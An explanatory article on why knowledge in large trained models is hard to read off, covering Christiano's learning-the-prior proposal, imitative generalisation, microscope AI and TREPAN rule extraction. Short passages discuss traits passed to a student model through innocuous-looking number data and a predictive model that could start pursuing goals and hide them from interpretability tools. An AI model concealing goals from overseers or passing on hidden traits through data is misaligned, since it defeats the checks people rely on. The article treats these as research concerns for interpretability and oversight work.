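# Extracting human-understandable knowledge from models trained on billions of examples

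## What does a model learn from billions of examples, and why can no one read it off?

Machine learning models find regularities in data and store them as numbers. A model trained on billions of images, sentences or medical records can often predict things that no person could, but people cannot learn what it has found by reading the data or the stored numbers. Extraction means turning what a trained model has learned into a form that people can understand and use without running the model. Scientists want to do this because a model may have learned something about nature that they do not know, and engineers and regulators want to know what a system has learned before they rely on it.

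Unlike earlier learning programs, neural networks do not write out what they learn in readable form. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two of the earlier programs. Meta-DENDRAL, developed at Stanford, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra from examples, and a later program, BACON, looked for constant ratios and products among measurements until it had an equation. A chemist could read such a rule and argue with it.

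### What training does

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers learned from data during training. A straight line drawn through points on a graph is a model with two parameters, its slope and its intercept. A neural network is also a model, but it can have billions of parameters, arranged in layers so that the output of one layer is the input of the next.

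Language models make the clearest example of how training works. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure scores it by the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

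Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $L$ is the loss, which is low when the network gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. The procedure then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole dataset. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' report on a family of open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest model's loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65 during one late stage of training. The typical probability it gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 44% to about 52%.

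The model learns things only because they lower this number. Knowing grammar, the capital of France, and the mistakes that users of some forum tend to make all help it predict the next word. The formula has no term for whether a person could understand $\theta$ afterwards.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and passes 6,144 numbers per token from each layer to the next, so a single token produces about 375,000 activations, not counting those inside the layers. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the broad training stage as exposure to "billions or trillions of examples" of text, pictures or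 audio. A developer might then train the model further on a large collection of radiological images, for example.

### How long the reading would take

Suppose a person gave ten seconds to each of a billion examples. That is ten billion seconds, or about 317 years without a break.

A billion short examples is a small dataset by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 11.3 trillion words by OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the text would take about 90,000 years, again without a break. This figure is rough because the data include computer code, mathematics and other languages, but no plausible correction would bring it within a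 human lifetime. Even at 300 words a minute, the top of the range Brysbaert gives for most adults, it would take 72,000 years. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, which would take nearly 200,000 years to read at 238 words a minute.

What a model has learned is hard to read off even when its training data is public. The K2-Horizon team published its 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, and anyone with enough disk space can download it. Much of the text has no human author, because about 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic.

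### Why more readers do not help

Even if people read every sentence of the text, they would miss a good deal of what the model learned, because it is not in any sentence. The reading would take one person ninety thousand years, but about 400,000 people reading full time, 2,000 hours a year, could finish in a year. That would be extremely expensive but possible.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) isolates the effect in an experiment. Its researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on statements of distance between known cities and places with made-up names. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337", which stood for Paris, to Sydney as 16,900 km. Each hidden place had about 5,000 statements, and all the known cities in them were at least 2,000 km away from it. The researchers then asked what country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there. The model gave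 answers that fit Paris at a rate well above chance, although no statement in its training data said that City 50337 was Paris. In a companion task, a model trained on the results of single coin flips, one per example, could afterwards tell whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts.

A person with a globe could solve the Paris puzzle too, but would need all three distances together. The first places the city somewhere on a circle, the second usually narrows it to two points, and the third shows which one is right. Someone given only one distance might know just that the city is far from Sydney, and someone who has seen a coin land heads once can't tell whether it is biased.

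Dividing the reading among many people separates these combinations. If we assign documents at random to $m$ readers, any given pair goes to the same reader with probability $1/m$, which is one in 400,000 for the workforce above. Sorting the documents by subject can make matters worse. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, through research on blood viscosity. No publication had directly linked the two. Giving all the fish-oil papers to one specialist and all the Raynaud's papers to another would have kept the two literatures apart, roughly as the organisation of medicine already had.

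The readers could pool their notes, which works when someone has decided beforehand what to record. To find the bias of the coin, for example, each reader counts heads and a clerk adds up the counts. But a reader who summarises a few million words has no reason to write down a stray distance to Sydney, because its importance depends on documents that other people are reading. People can find such connections, as Swanson did, but they have to suspect each link first and check them one at a time.

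### What samples and searches can find

People who work with large datasets read a random sample or search for particular words rather than trying to read everything, and they find a great deal with both methods.

What a reader can find in a sample of documents depends on how common it is. If a fraction $q$ of the documents contain something, a sample of $n$ documents includes at least one instance with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. If it appears in one document in a hundred, a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly include a case. If it appears in one in a million, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one, even though a corpus of a billion documents would contain about a thousand. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million documents, which would take most of a year to read nonstop at ten seconds each. Patterns that span several documents are even harder to find,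 because a sample of one document in a thousand includes both members of a given pair only one time in a million.

A pattern can also appear in every document of the sample and still escape notice. The K2-Horizon team trained its models on 2.3 million recorded sessions in which an AI system worked on a software project. The team deliberately varied the tasks, but in every session the project sat in a folder called /workspace. Comparing folder names across any ten sessions would have revealed this, but apparently no one did. The pattern came to light in evaluations that put the project in a different folder. The model kept looking for /workspace, and on tasks that did not state the folder, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%.

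Text search, by contrast, can find even the rarest string in the corpus, but only if someone can name it. It would find every mention of /workspace in seconds, but it can't identify /workspace as something to look for. Some of what a model learns also has no string to search for. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a "teacher" model that had a trait, such as a habit of favouring owls, and was made to generate only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences acquired the trait, even though a search for "owl" in the training data would have found nothing.

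Even when a dataset is small enough to read in full, experts can struggle to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers small datasets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, of the kind their pipeline produces with about 150 pairs each, and asked which behaviour a model would pick up from them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. Experts would probably do better on ordinary data, since Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to foresee. A frontier language model got 86% on the same set, so the text contained at least some of the clues needed to predict the effects.

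### Why the parameters are no easier to read

If reading the data is hopeless, reading the model itself seems more promising. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters, which take up 758 gigabytes, about one twenty-eighth the size of the published pre-training data. Training has also filtered the data, since the model cannot have kept everything and has presumably kept mostly what helps it predict.

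A model stores what it has learned in parameters that have no labels. The single parameter $G$ in Newton's law of gravitation has a name and a role because a physicist wrote the formula that contains it, but no one assigned a role to the two-hundred-billionth parameter of a language model. Even that parameter's position means little, because the units within a layer can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes.

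A parameter also has no meaning by itself. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. It multiplies by six when $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, and also when $w_1 = 6$ and $w_2 = 1$. Its behaviour depends only on the product, so $w_1$ doesn't stand for anything on its own. A real network has billions of parameters across dozens of layers, and the effect of each one also depends on the input. Someone who read every parameter still couldn't tell whether the model had learned where Paris is.

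Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. This usefully counters the idea of a mysterious black box, since every step of the computation can be inspected and consists of simple arithmetic. But the models are too large for a person to understand by reading through those steps, so much current research instead tries to break activations into patterns, called features, that a person can label.

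### What an extracted explanation is, and what it can be true of

From here on, "explanation" means any human-readable account of what a model has learned or how it computes, such as a rule, a formula, a labelled concept or a passage of text.

A bank has trained a network on millions of past loans, and the network now approves or refuses applications. An analyst studies its decisions and writes down two lines:

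> Refuse if repayments would exceed 40% of income.
> Otherwise approve, unless the applicant missed a payment in the past year.

This is an extraction. A clerk can apply the rule with a pencil, and the network can stay switched off.

Fidelity is how often the explanation gives the same output as the model. If the analyst runs both on 10,000 new applications and they agree on 9,400, the fidelity is 94%. But a perfect copy of the network would score 100% and explain nothing. Fidelity without explanation can still be useful to physicists, who train networks as fast stand-ins for slow simulations. Gambhir and colleagues point out that such a stand-in can be a black box as long as it accurately reproduces the simulation's predictions.

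Faithfulness is how far the explanation matches the way the model reaches its output. Suppose the bank's network relies mostly on the applicant's postcode and very little on income. In this city, people in some districts have low incomes and heavy repayments, so the rule and the network usually agree. The rule has high fidelity but is wrong about how the network decides. The analyst can show this by changing only the postcode on an application. The network's decision flips, while the rule gives the same answer because it does not mention postcodes. The difference matters in practice once well-paid people start moving into the poor districts, because the rule and the network will then disagree more often.

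A rule can describe the network exactly and still be wrong about borrowers, because the network learned something false. For example, people whose repayments exceed 40% of their income may not actually default more often, even if the network predicts that they will. A rule can also be good advice about lending even though the network has never followed it. Fidelity, the rate at which the rule agrees with the network, puts some limits on the rule's own accuracy. If the network predicts repayment correctly 85% of the time and the rule agrees with it 94% of the time, the rule's accuracy must lie between 79% and 91%, depending on whether they disagree where the network was right or where it was wrong. But this range applies only to the kind of cases used to measure these figures, and the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to.

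Gambhir and colleagues make a related distinction between "interpretability", which is understanding a model's structure, and "explainability", which is connecting that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. They note that Newton's law is equally interpretable whether $G$ has its measured value or is set to 1.0, though only the measured value describes the planets. Even explainability is not the same as truth, since existing knowledge may be mistaken and a real discovery may not fit it. The loan rule could seem sensible to every banker and still be wrong. An analyst can check the rule against the network by running the network on a pile of applications, but checking it against the world requires lending money to people the network would have refused and seeing whether they repay.

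## Why want a written rule when the model already predicts well?

If the bank's network predicts repayment well, the bank can reasonably keep using it without a written rule as long as new applicants resemble past ones. But a network that relies on postcodes will start making mistakes when the districts change, and the bank can't foresee this from the network's good record on past loans. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases people use it on.

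Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the trouble comes partly from the prior, which is how plausible a claim seems before anyone consults the data. Many rules fit any given dataset, and which one a neural network learns depends on technical details of its training. It may learn the rule with the smallest parameters, for example, or the one that small adjustments reach most easily. Christiano objected that none of these criteria comes close to matching what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data. The mismatch hardly matters on cases like the training ones, where the rules that fit all agree, but they can disagree badly on new kinds of cases.

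A person who can read the rule can catch some of these mistakes in advance. A loan officer who read the rule "refuse anyone from these four districts" would realise that it depended on who lived there at the time.

Readable knowledge might also help with questions whose answers no one can check. Developers can train a model to answer a question only if people can recognise a good answer. On questions people can judge, a model that gives the answer people expect scores as well as one that gives its best answer, so training doesn't favour either. The two may then give different answers to questions where the models contain information that people lack. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

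### From a readable dataset to an unreadable one

Christiano's proposal, "learning the prior", starts from a dataset $D$ of easy questions $x$ with known answers $y$. A second set, $D^*$, contains new questions. In his example, $D$ holds forecasting questions from the last few years and $D^*$ holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning.

If $D$ and $D^*$ are both small, machine learning is unnecessary. A person can study $D$, learn what they can from it, and then spend some time on each question in $D^*$.

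Now suppose that a person can still study $D$, but $D^*$ contains a million questions, too many for anyone to pay for careful forecasts on all of them. People could answer a random sample of 10,000, and developers could train a network to predict what those people would say about the other 990,000. This use of the network is fairly safe, because it learns from a random sample of $D^*$ and is applied to the rest of $D^*$. People have already done the risky part, which was applying lessons from the past to the future.

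Readers of the proposal pointed out that even this has a gap. Suppose a network trains on $N$ human answers and then handles $10N$ further questions, and each of its answers has a 1 in $10N$ chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He also expected an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it.

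In the case that motivates the proposal, $D$ contains billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. Christiano therefore introduces $Z$, a few pages of background text that stand in for the dataset. A person takes $Z$ as given and uses it to answer each question. For forecasting, $Z$ might contain a few explicit models for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world, and estimates of many quantities. A computer searches for the $Z$ that works best.

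### How the search scores a text

The search looks for the text $Z^*$ that gets the highest score on this objective:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \left[\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)\right]$$

$\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability a person assigns to the text $Z$ being true, judging only by its content. A text full of odd coincidences gets a low value.

The function $f(y \mid x, Z)$ is a network's estimate of the probability a person would give to the answer $y$ to question $x$ if they believed $Z$. The sum covers the whole dataset, using the correct answer to each question. It has the same form as a language model's training loss, with the sign reversed. A text $Z$ scores well if people who believed it would have given high probability to what happened.

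People supply only a small part of the judgements. They answer a sample of questions, one example at a time, with the current draft of $Z$ to refer to. The network learns to imitate their answers and then evaluates the billions of examples. As the search moves to new drafts, people answer more questions using those drafts so that the imitation stays accurate.

This avoids the problem of dividing up the reading. In the puzzle about hidden cities, suppose a draft of $Z$ contains the sentence "City 50337 is Paris". Someone with a globe can check that this fits a distance of 16,900 km to Sydney without seeing any other distance. The sentence slightly raises the score on each of the thousands of statements about the city, and the search adds up these gains. No person has to notice the connection, although something has to propose the sentence.

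Christiano argues that facts about the dataset would end up in $Z$ rather than hidden in $f$, because $f$ never trains on the right answers. It trains only to match what a person would say given $Z$, so a fact about the data improves the score only if it appears in $Z$, where people can read it.

A simpler scheme would train a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, replied that nothing in it forces the explanation to match the model's actual reasoning. The explanation could fail in the same way as the loan rule that never mentioned postcodes. $Z$ can't fail in quite that way, because it is scored on the predictions people make with it. As long as $f$ imitates people well, there is no separate predictor whose reasoning could stay hidden.

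Once the search ends, people use $Z^*$ to answer a random sample of $D^*$, and a network trained to imitate those answers handles the rest. Barnes calls a simplified version of this procedure "imitative generalisation". She suggests that in practice people would compare two texts, or two answers, and pick the more likely one, which is easier than estimating the probability of a text and gives the search enough information.

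### Huskies on snow

Barnes's own example is about dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name all the breeds. They have a collection of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow, and they need to label a new collection in which some huskies stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs perfectly:

> A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
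> If the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, it shows a husky.

Ordinary training doesn't particularly favor the first rule, and a network could easily learn the second. A person would find the first far more believable, even without knowing what a husky looks like, because people expect a breed's name to depend on the dog.

Suppose the prior favours the wolf-like dog rule by 15 nats. Nats measure differences in natural log-probability, so 15 nats means odds of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million to one. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so their sums are equal and the wolf-like dog rule scores 15 nats higher on the objective. The margin would be the same with a billion photographs. A labeller given this rule then answers "husky" for a fluffy, wolf-like dog on grass.

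Suppose we now add a few photographs on which the rules disagree, such as short-haired dogs on snow labelled "husky". If the snow rule gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on each photograph and the wolf-like rule gives it 0.01, each photograph favours the snow rule by $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$ nats. The wolf-like rule started ahead by odds of three million to one, and after three photographs it still leads by 1.2 nats. After the fourth, the snow rule leads by 3.4 nats.

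Adopting this rule is right if those labels are correct, since whoever made the collection apparently used "husky" to mean something different. But the rule makes no sense if the labels are typing errors.

The prior looks even weaker on a dataset of realistic size. Over a billion photographs, an average predictive advantage of fifteen billionths of a nat per photograph is enough to cancel it. So the human prior mostly decides between texts that predict almost equally well. A text that mentions snow will usually beat one that describes only the dog, because photographs of huskies have snow in them more often than photographs of greyhounds.

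This need not do any harm, because $Z$ can include both the fact that huskies are fluffy, wolf-like dogs and the fact that the photographs in this collection usually show them on snow. A labeller given both facts and a new set of photographs would know which one to rely on. A network that has learned to add up white pixels can't make this distinction, which is perhaps the best argument for putting the knowledge into words.

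### The connection with Bayesian updating

The objective comes from Bayes' theorem, which tells a reasoner how to revise a prior after seeing data:

$$P(Z \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid Z)\,P(Z)}{P(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of $Z$ after the reasoner has taken $D$ into account. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the examples are independent once $Z$ is known, $\log P(D \mid Z)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual answers. $\log P(D)$ is the same for every $Z$, so it doesn't affect which $Z$ scores highest. The text that scores highest on Christiano's objective is therefore the one a person would find most probable after reading all of $D$ and updating perfectly. The person supplies the prior and judges what $Z$ implies about single cases, and the computer does the updating on all of $D$, which would take a person thousands of years.

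In the husky example, the odds start at 3.3 million to one for the wolf-like dog. They fall to about 3.4 to one after three awkward photographs, and after a fourth they are about 29 to one against.

At odds of 3.4 to one, a careful reasoner would keep both rules in mind, but the search as written keeps only one text. Christiano wanted $Z$ to include this uncertainty. For instance, $Z$ might describe the reproduction number of an epidemic as equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3, and people would then give less confident forecasts. On this reading, the first term of the objective measures how far the beliefs in $Z$ are from the person's initial beliefs.

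### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, known for studying what happens inside neural networks, had already suggested another way to use a model's knowledge without relying on its answers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah, calls the idea "microscope AI". Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation.

The procedure is to train a model only to predict some body of data, examine its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge, rather than the model's outputs, to decide what to do. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, whose users get translations, while users of the corresponding microscope would get all the knowledge about languages that the system had learned in order to translate. Olah had earlier compared pictures of a network's internals to a telescope, through which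 an astronomer learns much more about the stars than about the telescope itself.

The approach has three claimed safety benefits. First, no one deploys an agent-like system, meaning one that acts in the world to achieve a goal. Second, people inspect the knowledge before they use it, so they can reject a concept that would generalise badly, such as snow as a sign of huskies. Third, a model that only predicts data, without accounting for how people will respond to its predictions, has no means of manipulating them.

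The last benefit depends on training a model that only predicts, which may be difficult. A model that predicts a skilled chess player's next move probably has to search for good moves itself, and a model that predicts companies or governments may have to search for good plans. Researchers would need tools that can tell whether a system is searching only to make predictions or has begun to pursue goals of its own, and the tools would have to work before such a system learned to hide those goals from them.

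Microscopes also have an economic problem because they work by improving people's understanding, which helps with a few important decisions but is too slow for steering a robot or answering thousands of customers. According to Hubinger, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. He put more weight on other uses of the same tools, such as checking a model for problems before its release, but he hadn't quite given up on microscopes. A group of developers with a large lead, for example, might be able to make do with them for some time.

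Barnes noticed that microscope AI and imitative generalisation both need a form in which people can understand everything a network has learned. In microscope AI, people train the network first and then try to extract that form from it, whereas in imitative generalisation they search among readable forms from the start. Both methods fail if there is no readable form of what a particular network has learned.

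### A network with labels

Barnes suggests that $Z$ could be an annotated neural network instead of plain text, with notes such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the parameters and the notes together, and it could start from a network already trained on $D$. A labeller would run the network on a photograph, see that the detectors for pointed ears, thick fur and a tail had responded, and conclude that the photograph shows a husky.

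This makes $Z$ much shorter, because it can leave some parts unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person doing the labelling. Given only a text, that person would need instructions for finding edges from the brightness of individual pixels, then shapes from edges, and so on up to ears. They could leave those steps to the machine if they had a labelled network, and reason about the ears.

However, the notes may be false. Suppose someone attaches the note "husky detector" to a part of the network that detects snow. Predictions on the training photographs are just as good as before, so the second term of the objective does not change, and only the prior can penalize the false note. A person who examined the connections would see that a strong snow signal could set off the husky output with no contribution from ears, fur or tail, and would judge that a real husky detector was unlikely to work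 like that. But examining the connections is much harder than reading two sentences about dogs.

OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, gives a partial idea of what such an object would look like. By studying the images, its developers learned a good deal about how to tell dog breeds apart. Barnes thought it was too early to tell whether tools like this could let a person use everything a network has learned.

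### Three difficulties with readable knowledge

Finding a good text $Z$ may be much harder than training a network. Training improves a network by changing its parameters slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts, and replacing "wolf" with "fox" may change every prediction at once. Christiano suggested having people write candidate texts or propose edits to the current one, and training a model to imitate their suggestions. The search could then be over that model's internal numbers, which can be changed slightly. This was only a hope in 2020, but it is more plausible now that language models can draft and revise hypotheses themselves.

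Barnes thought the biggest problem was that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. Diagrams would help with dog breeds, largely because people can already recognise most of the relevant features by sight. She saw much less hope of helping a person follow instructions about how proteins fold, since no one can judge that by sight. A labelled network avoids the problem by leaving the hard parts unexplained, but then no one can judge whether those parts are plausible, which was the reason for wanting a readable $Z$.

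One critic objected to the prior itself, saying that people are very bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that no better prior is available. If people think a network's preferences are better than their own, they can adopt those, so they should never do worse. This seems right only if they can tell when their own judgement is worse. A nineteenth-century physicist would have confidently given quantum mechanics a very low prior. Enough data would have overcome it, as four photographs did in the husky example, but only if the search had kept such an outlandish text as a candidate.

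Judging a long text is even harder. If $Z$ consists of 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000. If any statement is certainly false, the chance is zero. Real statements support and contradict one another, so the probability that all of them are true depends on how they fit together, and no one can hold a thousand statements in mind at once.

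The usual reply is that the search needs only comparisons. A person can often tell whether an edit makes a text more or less plausible without estimating the probability of the whole text. AI assistants could help by splitting the question into smaller ones or by arguing opposite sides before a human judge. The hope is that many small judgements add up to a sound judgement of the whole.

Someone who checks the statements in a text only one or two at a time can't always tell an impossible text from a fairly plausible one. Suppose a text makes three statements about one roll of a fair four-sided die: "it landed on 1 or 2", "it landed on 1 or 3" and "it landed on 2 or 3". Each statement has a probability of one half and each pair has a probability of one quarter, but all three can't be true together. If the last statement is changed to "it landed on 1 or 4", those probabilities stay the same,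 but all three statements are true whenever the die lands on 1, which happens a quarter of the time. There are similar examples for larger groups of statements.

The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving also doubted that a large $Z$ would divide into separate topics for people to judge one by one. A model that generates statements can move from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of small changes. Neighbouring statements depend heavily on each other, but the first and last are almost independent, and there is no obvious place to divide the series. Irving hoped that the misleading cases might be distinctive enough to recognise, or that each would have a short counterargument, but neither is known to be true.

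### How large must Z be?

Christiano never expected a few pages to be enough. Forecasters who relied on them would not do as well as a person who had practised on $D$ for years, let alone a network trained on all of it. He originally proposed making $Z$ enormous. It might be a whole library, or a text of trillions of words that is never written out in full, with a second model producing any part of it on request. Two AI systems would debate what $Z$ implied about a question, citing short passages, and the human judge would read only those passages.

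About a year later, in the comments below the proposal, he wrote that he had mostly moved away from this picture. A network's parameters are already a condensed version of the data, and $Z$ only has to do as well as the network, so he expected it to be "roughly the same size as the neural network parameters". He was uneasy because a $Z$ that matches the network's predictions probably has to look a lot like the network, and he wondered whether the proposal then partly restated the original problem. He decided to work first on the case where a person has plenty of time to study a $Z$ of that size, and to consider people with less time later.

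Irving came to a similar view. If they are right, learning the prior more or less becomes microscope AI, where $Z$ is the trained network plus whatever explanation makes it intelligible.

It is hard to know how long such an explanation would be. One with a word for each parameter of the largest K2-Horizon model would be 379 billion words long and take about 3,000 years to read without a break. That is a thirtieth of the time needed to read the training data, but still far too long for a person. Hubinger reports a more encouraging guess from Olah, who thought that enough effort could turn a network into code that people could understand. Olah guessed that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. At ten seconds a line, one person reading without a break would need nine and a half years for thirty million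 lines, so a team could manage it.

Olah based his optimism on image networks such as InceptionV1, which has roughly seven million parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 50,000 times as many. He had found that better networks tended to have clearer concepts, and he expected this to continue until models reached roughly human level. He thought their concepts would stay sharp beyond that point but become alien to people. If so, models would become harder to interpret just as they began to contain knowledge that people lack.

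The size of $Z$ matters most to anyone who wants to replace the network, because a replacement has to do as well as the network on every question, including the rare ones. A doctor who hopes to find one unknown warning sign in a model of medical records needs only a sentence or two of $Z$. Most of the later work has pursued goals like the doctor's.

### What people have built since

Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and that still seems to be true. No published system appears to run the whole procedure, with a human prior, on a dataset too large to read. Some AI systems search data for explanations in words. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers before it writes a report, and independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. These reports are readable,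 as $Z$ should be, but the system doesn't use Christiano's objective to choose them.

A narrower version of microscope AI has had more of a following. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term for training a network on a dataset and then examining it for patterns that may be new to science. This definition doesn't require that the network go unused afterwards. According to the paper, current methods already allow some versions of this, depending on what one wants to learn, but most scientists can't use them because few people know machine learning, interpretability and their own subject well enough to recognise an important new pattern.

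*Glyph* (2026), a recent attempt with clinical data, took the concepts its system had found that were significantly associated with a future disease and generated a description of each. It counted a concept as interpretable if the description distinguished cases with at least 75% accuracy. For concepts from radiology reports, 88.6% passed at the original site, and 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations held up at two other sites. The developers had expected a high rate because these concepts came from text in which doctors had already described what they saw. A concept can also pass the test without adding to what doctors know, because the test measures whether a person can understand the concept.

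Automation may ease the shortage of expertise. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that investigates other AI models autonomously, choosing from a library of 32 analysis methods, and reports that the system can uncover previously unrecognised risks in models that laboratories use. Relying on such a system gives up part of what Olah wanted, though, because people then have to trust an agent to tell them what it found.

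*wiki ai*, a forum post from November 2025, borrows the idea more loosely. It proposes that language models could become more like microscopes by showing users what percentage of people, and what kinds of people, would give each answer to a question. A model trained to predict human writing must hold a lot of this information, and the post suggests that people might trust the raw statistics more than a polished answer. Showing the statistics would make the model's knowledge easier to browse but wouldn't explain how the model arrived at it.

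The plan to use models as microscopes instead of agents has become a minor theme among safety researchers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a model works, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for interventions that help with particular safety tasks. Microscope AI as Olah imagined it would need something close to ambitious interpretability. But the main safety applications in the survey are editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring it, which all concern models that people continue to use.

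Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), who would like to make scientific discoveries this way, offer the sharpest recent criticism. In *From Observation to Insight*, they object that interpretability explains the model and not the world. They cite a study in which models predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probing them revealed no sign that they had learned Newton's mechanics. Interpretability arguably worked there, because it showed that the models didn't contain what the researchers were looking for. Posner and colleagues conclude that a model has to organise its knowledge into reusable mechanisms while it is learning, because no one can extract mechanisms afterwards from a model that never formed them. They have their own design in mind, but their argument also favours Christiano's approach over Olah's, because learning the prior makes a believable explanation a requirement of the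 search itself.

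## When can a network be replaced by a formula or a set of rules?

The bank's analyst wrote a lending rule by studying the network's decisions. Computer scientists began to automate this kind of work around 1990, when a typical network had at most a few dozen hidden units (the units between its inputs and its output). Several early programs turned each unit into rules, which usually produced far too many rules to read. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that only has to run the network and record its answers, without access to the network's internals.

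### Growing a tree from a network's answers

TREPAN produces a decision tree, which is a flow chart. Each branching point tests something about the case, and each end point, or leaf, gives an answer. The program first runs the network on all the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's answers, because the tree has to match the network, mistakes included. It then adds one test at a time, always at the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

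$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

Here reach is the fraction of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the fraction of those cases on which the leaf agrees with the network. A leaf that 20% of cases reach and that agrees with the network 90% of the time scores 0.02, while one that 5% reach and that agrees half the time scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

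Programs that grow trees directly from data run short of examples near the bottom of the tree. With 303 patients, four successive even splits leave about 19 in each branch. TREPAN can generate more cases. It draws a random value for each input from the values in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the branch, and runs the network on the result. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. A test can be a single condition or a count, such as "at least two of these three symptoms". Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests in their experiments.

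Because TREPAN draws each value separately, some of the cases it invents are absurd. It might give a 20-year-old loan applicant thirty years of employment, and part of the tree may end up describing people who don't exist. But separate draws also produce useful cases that are rare in the real data. For the bank, these would include well-paid people in poor districts, and the network's refusals would show that it relies on postcodes.

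Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN on four tasks with C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees from the data alone. Two of the tasks involved recognising stretches of DNA. The percentages are for cases held back from training, and the numbers of tests are averages.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
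| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party of US legislators, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On all four tasks, the trees extracted from the networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Extraction still lost some of what the networks had learned. The tree and the network disagreed about 4.1% of the legislators, and the accuracy figures imply that the network was right about twice as often as the tree in those cases.

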